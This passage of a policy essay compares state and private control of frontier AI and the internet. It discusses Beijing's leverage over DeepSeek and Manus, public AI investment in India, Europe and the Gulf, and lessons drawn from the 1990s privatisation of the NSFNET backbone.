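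China's best-known AI laboratory, DeepSeek, began with private money. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 with profits from his hedge fund, according to BGR's *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?*. When it first took outside money in 2026, he led the funding round himself and kept control, according to Jiang (2026), *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. A second round that October raised about $15 billion. State-owned investors supplied 27% of it, but the national AI fund put in only about $150 million, or 1%. Tencent and the battery maker CATL were among the biggest investors, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race*.

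Companies in China that want to avoid state money have few alternatives. State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the capital one data firm tracked in the country's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021 (Chen, 2026, *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*). The state can therefore influence which companies grow without owning a majority stake in any of them.

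Its other tools, according to the Cairo Review, include Communist Party channels inside companies, cybersecurity reviews, data rules, compulsory registration of models, government purchasing and the allocation of computing power. State-owned companies are also building large computing centres, which private laboratories may come to rely on. By September 2026 regulators had reportedly opened a data-security investigation into DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, after Anthropic accused them of routing sensitive data through its Claude models. After the unconfirmed report, shares in Z.AI and MiniMax, two Chinese developers that were not targets of the investigation, fell by as much as 7.4% and 6.3%, according to Bloomberg's *Chinese AI firms fall on report of DeepSeek, Moonshot probe*.

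The clearest case is Manus, a company based in Singapore. China reversed its completed sale to Meta, an American company, although China owned neither of them. Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as market research with little supervision. Its founders started it in China, then closed their offices there in July 2025 and moved to Singapore without asking Chinese regulators. Meta bought it that December for more than $2 billion. Reuters' *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* reports that China's economic planning agency ordered the companies to undo the sale in April 2026, and that the authorities had already barred the two founders from leaving the country. Meta cut its operational and data links with Manus by June (Lee, 2026, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*), and in August Manus said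 it was becoming independent again (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026).

With this much power, the government has little need to seize a laboratory. The Cairo Review argues that a takeover would also be self-defeating, because the laboratories depend on engineers who can leave, contact with researchers abroad and the freedom to change products quickly. A laboratory that had to answer to officials could fall behind even with all the chips the state could give it. The essay predicts harder measures only in unusual circumstances, such as a crisis over Taiwan, a serious AI accident or a laboratory that became indispensable and refused guidance. Even then, it predicts that Beijing would start with stricter licences and compulsory access, and seize a laboratory only as a last resort.

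The Manus case gives this argument some support, since the founders had moved abroad partly to escape Chinese limits on sending technology and capital overseas. But they were also avoiding American limits on investment in Chinese AI. AsiaOne's *Meta pokes holes in China's great AI firewall* warns that the order came at a bad time, because American AI startups had raised nearly $270 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than 13 times as much as Chinese ones. Yet DeepSeek's October round equaled over 70% of what all Chinese AI startups had raised in that first quarter. The order may have made foreign investors more cautious, but it did not stop a leading laboratory from raising money in China.

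### Public money in India, Europe and the Gulf

Other governments are investing in AI earlier in their industries' development than the United States did. India's national AI programme pays for computing power that local developers can use, and Kalash cites reports that the government may take a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI, in return. The European Union is raising money for large public-private computing centres it calls AI factories and gigafactories. Gulf states are investing through their sovereign wealth funds.

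These governments mainly want to avoid depending on foreign companies, which is different from controlling domestic ones. A European computing centre could run American or Chinese models, and the EU would own the centre without deciding what the models do. It is too early to tell whether public investment will give these governments more say later.

### Four cases compared

| Technology | Who began it | Who operates it | Who can overrule the operator |
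|---|---|---|---|
| US internet | ARPA and NSF, with universities and contractors | Private companies | Agencies and courts, using surveillance, wiretap and competition law |
| US frontier AI | Private companies, drawing on decades of public research | Private companies | Officials can block some sales but have weak powers to dictate a product; courts can overrule them |
| Chinese internet | Public research institutes and the state telephone system | State-owned carriers run the networks; mostly private firms run the services | The party and state, with little resistance from courts |
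| Chinese frontier AI | Mostly private companies | Mostly private companies | The party and state, with little resistance from courts |

In the last column, the power to overrule a company varies more between the two countries than between the two technologies within either country. A Chinese AI company with private founders has less protection from its government than an American internet company whose industry began with public money. If the starting point decided who ended up in control, the two cases that began in public hands should instead resemble each other, and so should the two that began in private hands.

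This counts against any claim that origins always decide the outcome. It can't show how much origins matter, because four cases are too few to separate their effect from the other differences between the United States and China. The cases are also not independent, because Google and Alibaba each appear in both their country's internet and its AI industry, and China adopted protocols that Americans had designed. The table also includes no frontier AI that a government started and still runs, which would be the most informative case.

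Frontier AI is also very young. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 about six years ago. Six years after the NSFNET backbone closed, Kesan and Shah were still worried about the backbone companies, and Facebook and YouTube did not exist. Anyone predicting the internet's future from the companies that controlled it then would have picked the wrong companies and possibly the wrong part of the industry.

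### Decisions that mattered in the 1990s

Kesan and Shah assume the government was right to privatize the backbone, and blame the disappointing results on how it did so. They recommend that governments make such decisions in public, treat an existing contractor like any other competitor, and plan for how rival networks will connect. Officials can do all three whether a technology began in a public laboratory or a private one.

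The first decision was about access, which NSF limited by banning commercial traffic. In AI, the companies mostly set the terms of access. Kalash proposes that companies receiving public computing power, data, electricity or contracts should give something back, such as cheap computing for startups and universities or access for independent researchers. He also wants these companies to guarantee that essential public services could keep running if one of them failed. A government can bargain for such terms only while it has something the companies want, as NSF did before the handover.

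Interconnection matters less for AI models than it did for the internet, because a person using Claude loses nothing when someone else uses a different model. The closest equivalent is when a business builds its products on another company's model. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy the coding startup. Windsurf's customers could still use other models, but a startup with no good substitute would be as vulnerable as the small networks that depended on UUNET. Ordinary users could also find it harder to leave as AI assistants accumulate their files, passwords and past conversations. A rule that let people take this information to a competitor would be easier to introduce before companies built their businesses around keeping it. A voluntary standard might not be enough, since a dominant company could decline to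 adopt it.

The Pentagon buys AI from several suppliers, so it has so far avoided the mistake NSF made with .com names. Having several suppliers may protect it less than it appears to, because most AI developers depend on Nvidia's chips and a few cloud companies. If two models run in the same company's data centres, a customer who switches between them still depends on that company.
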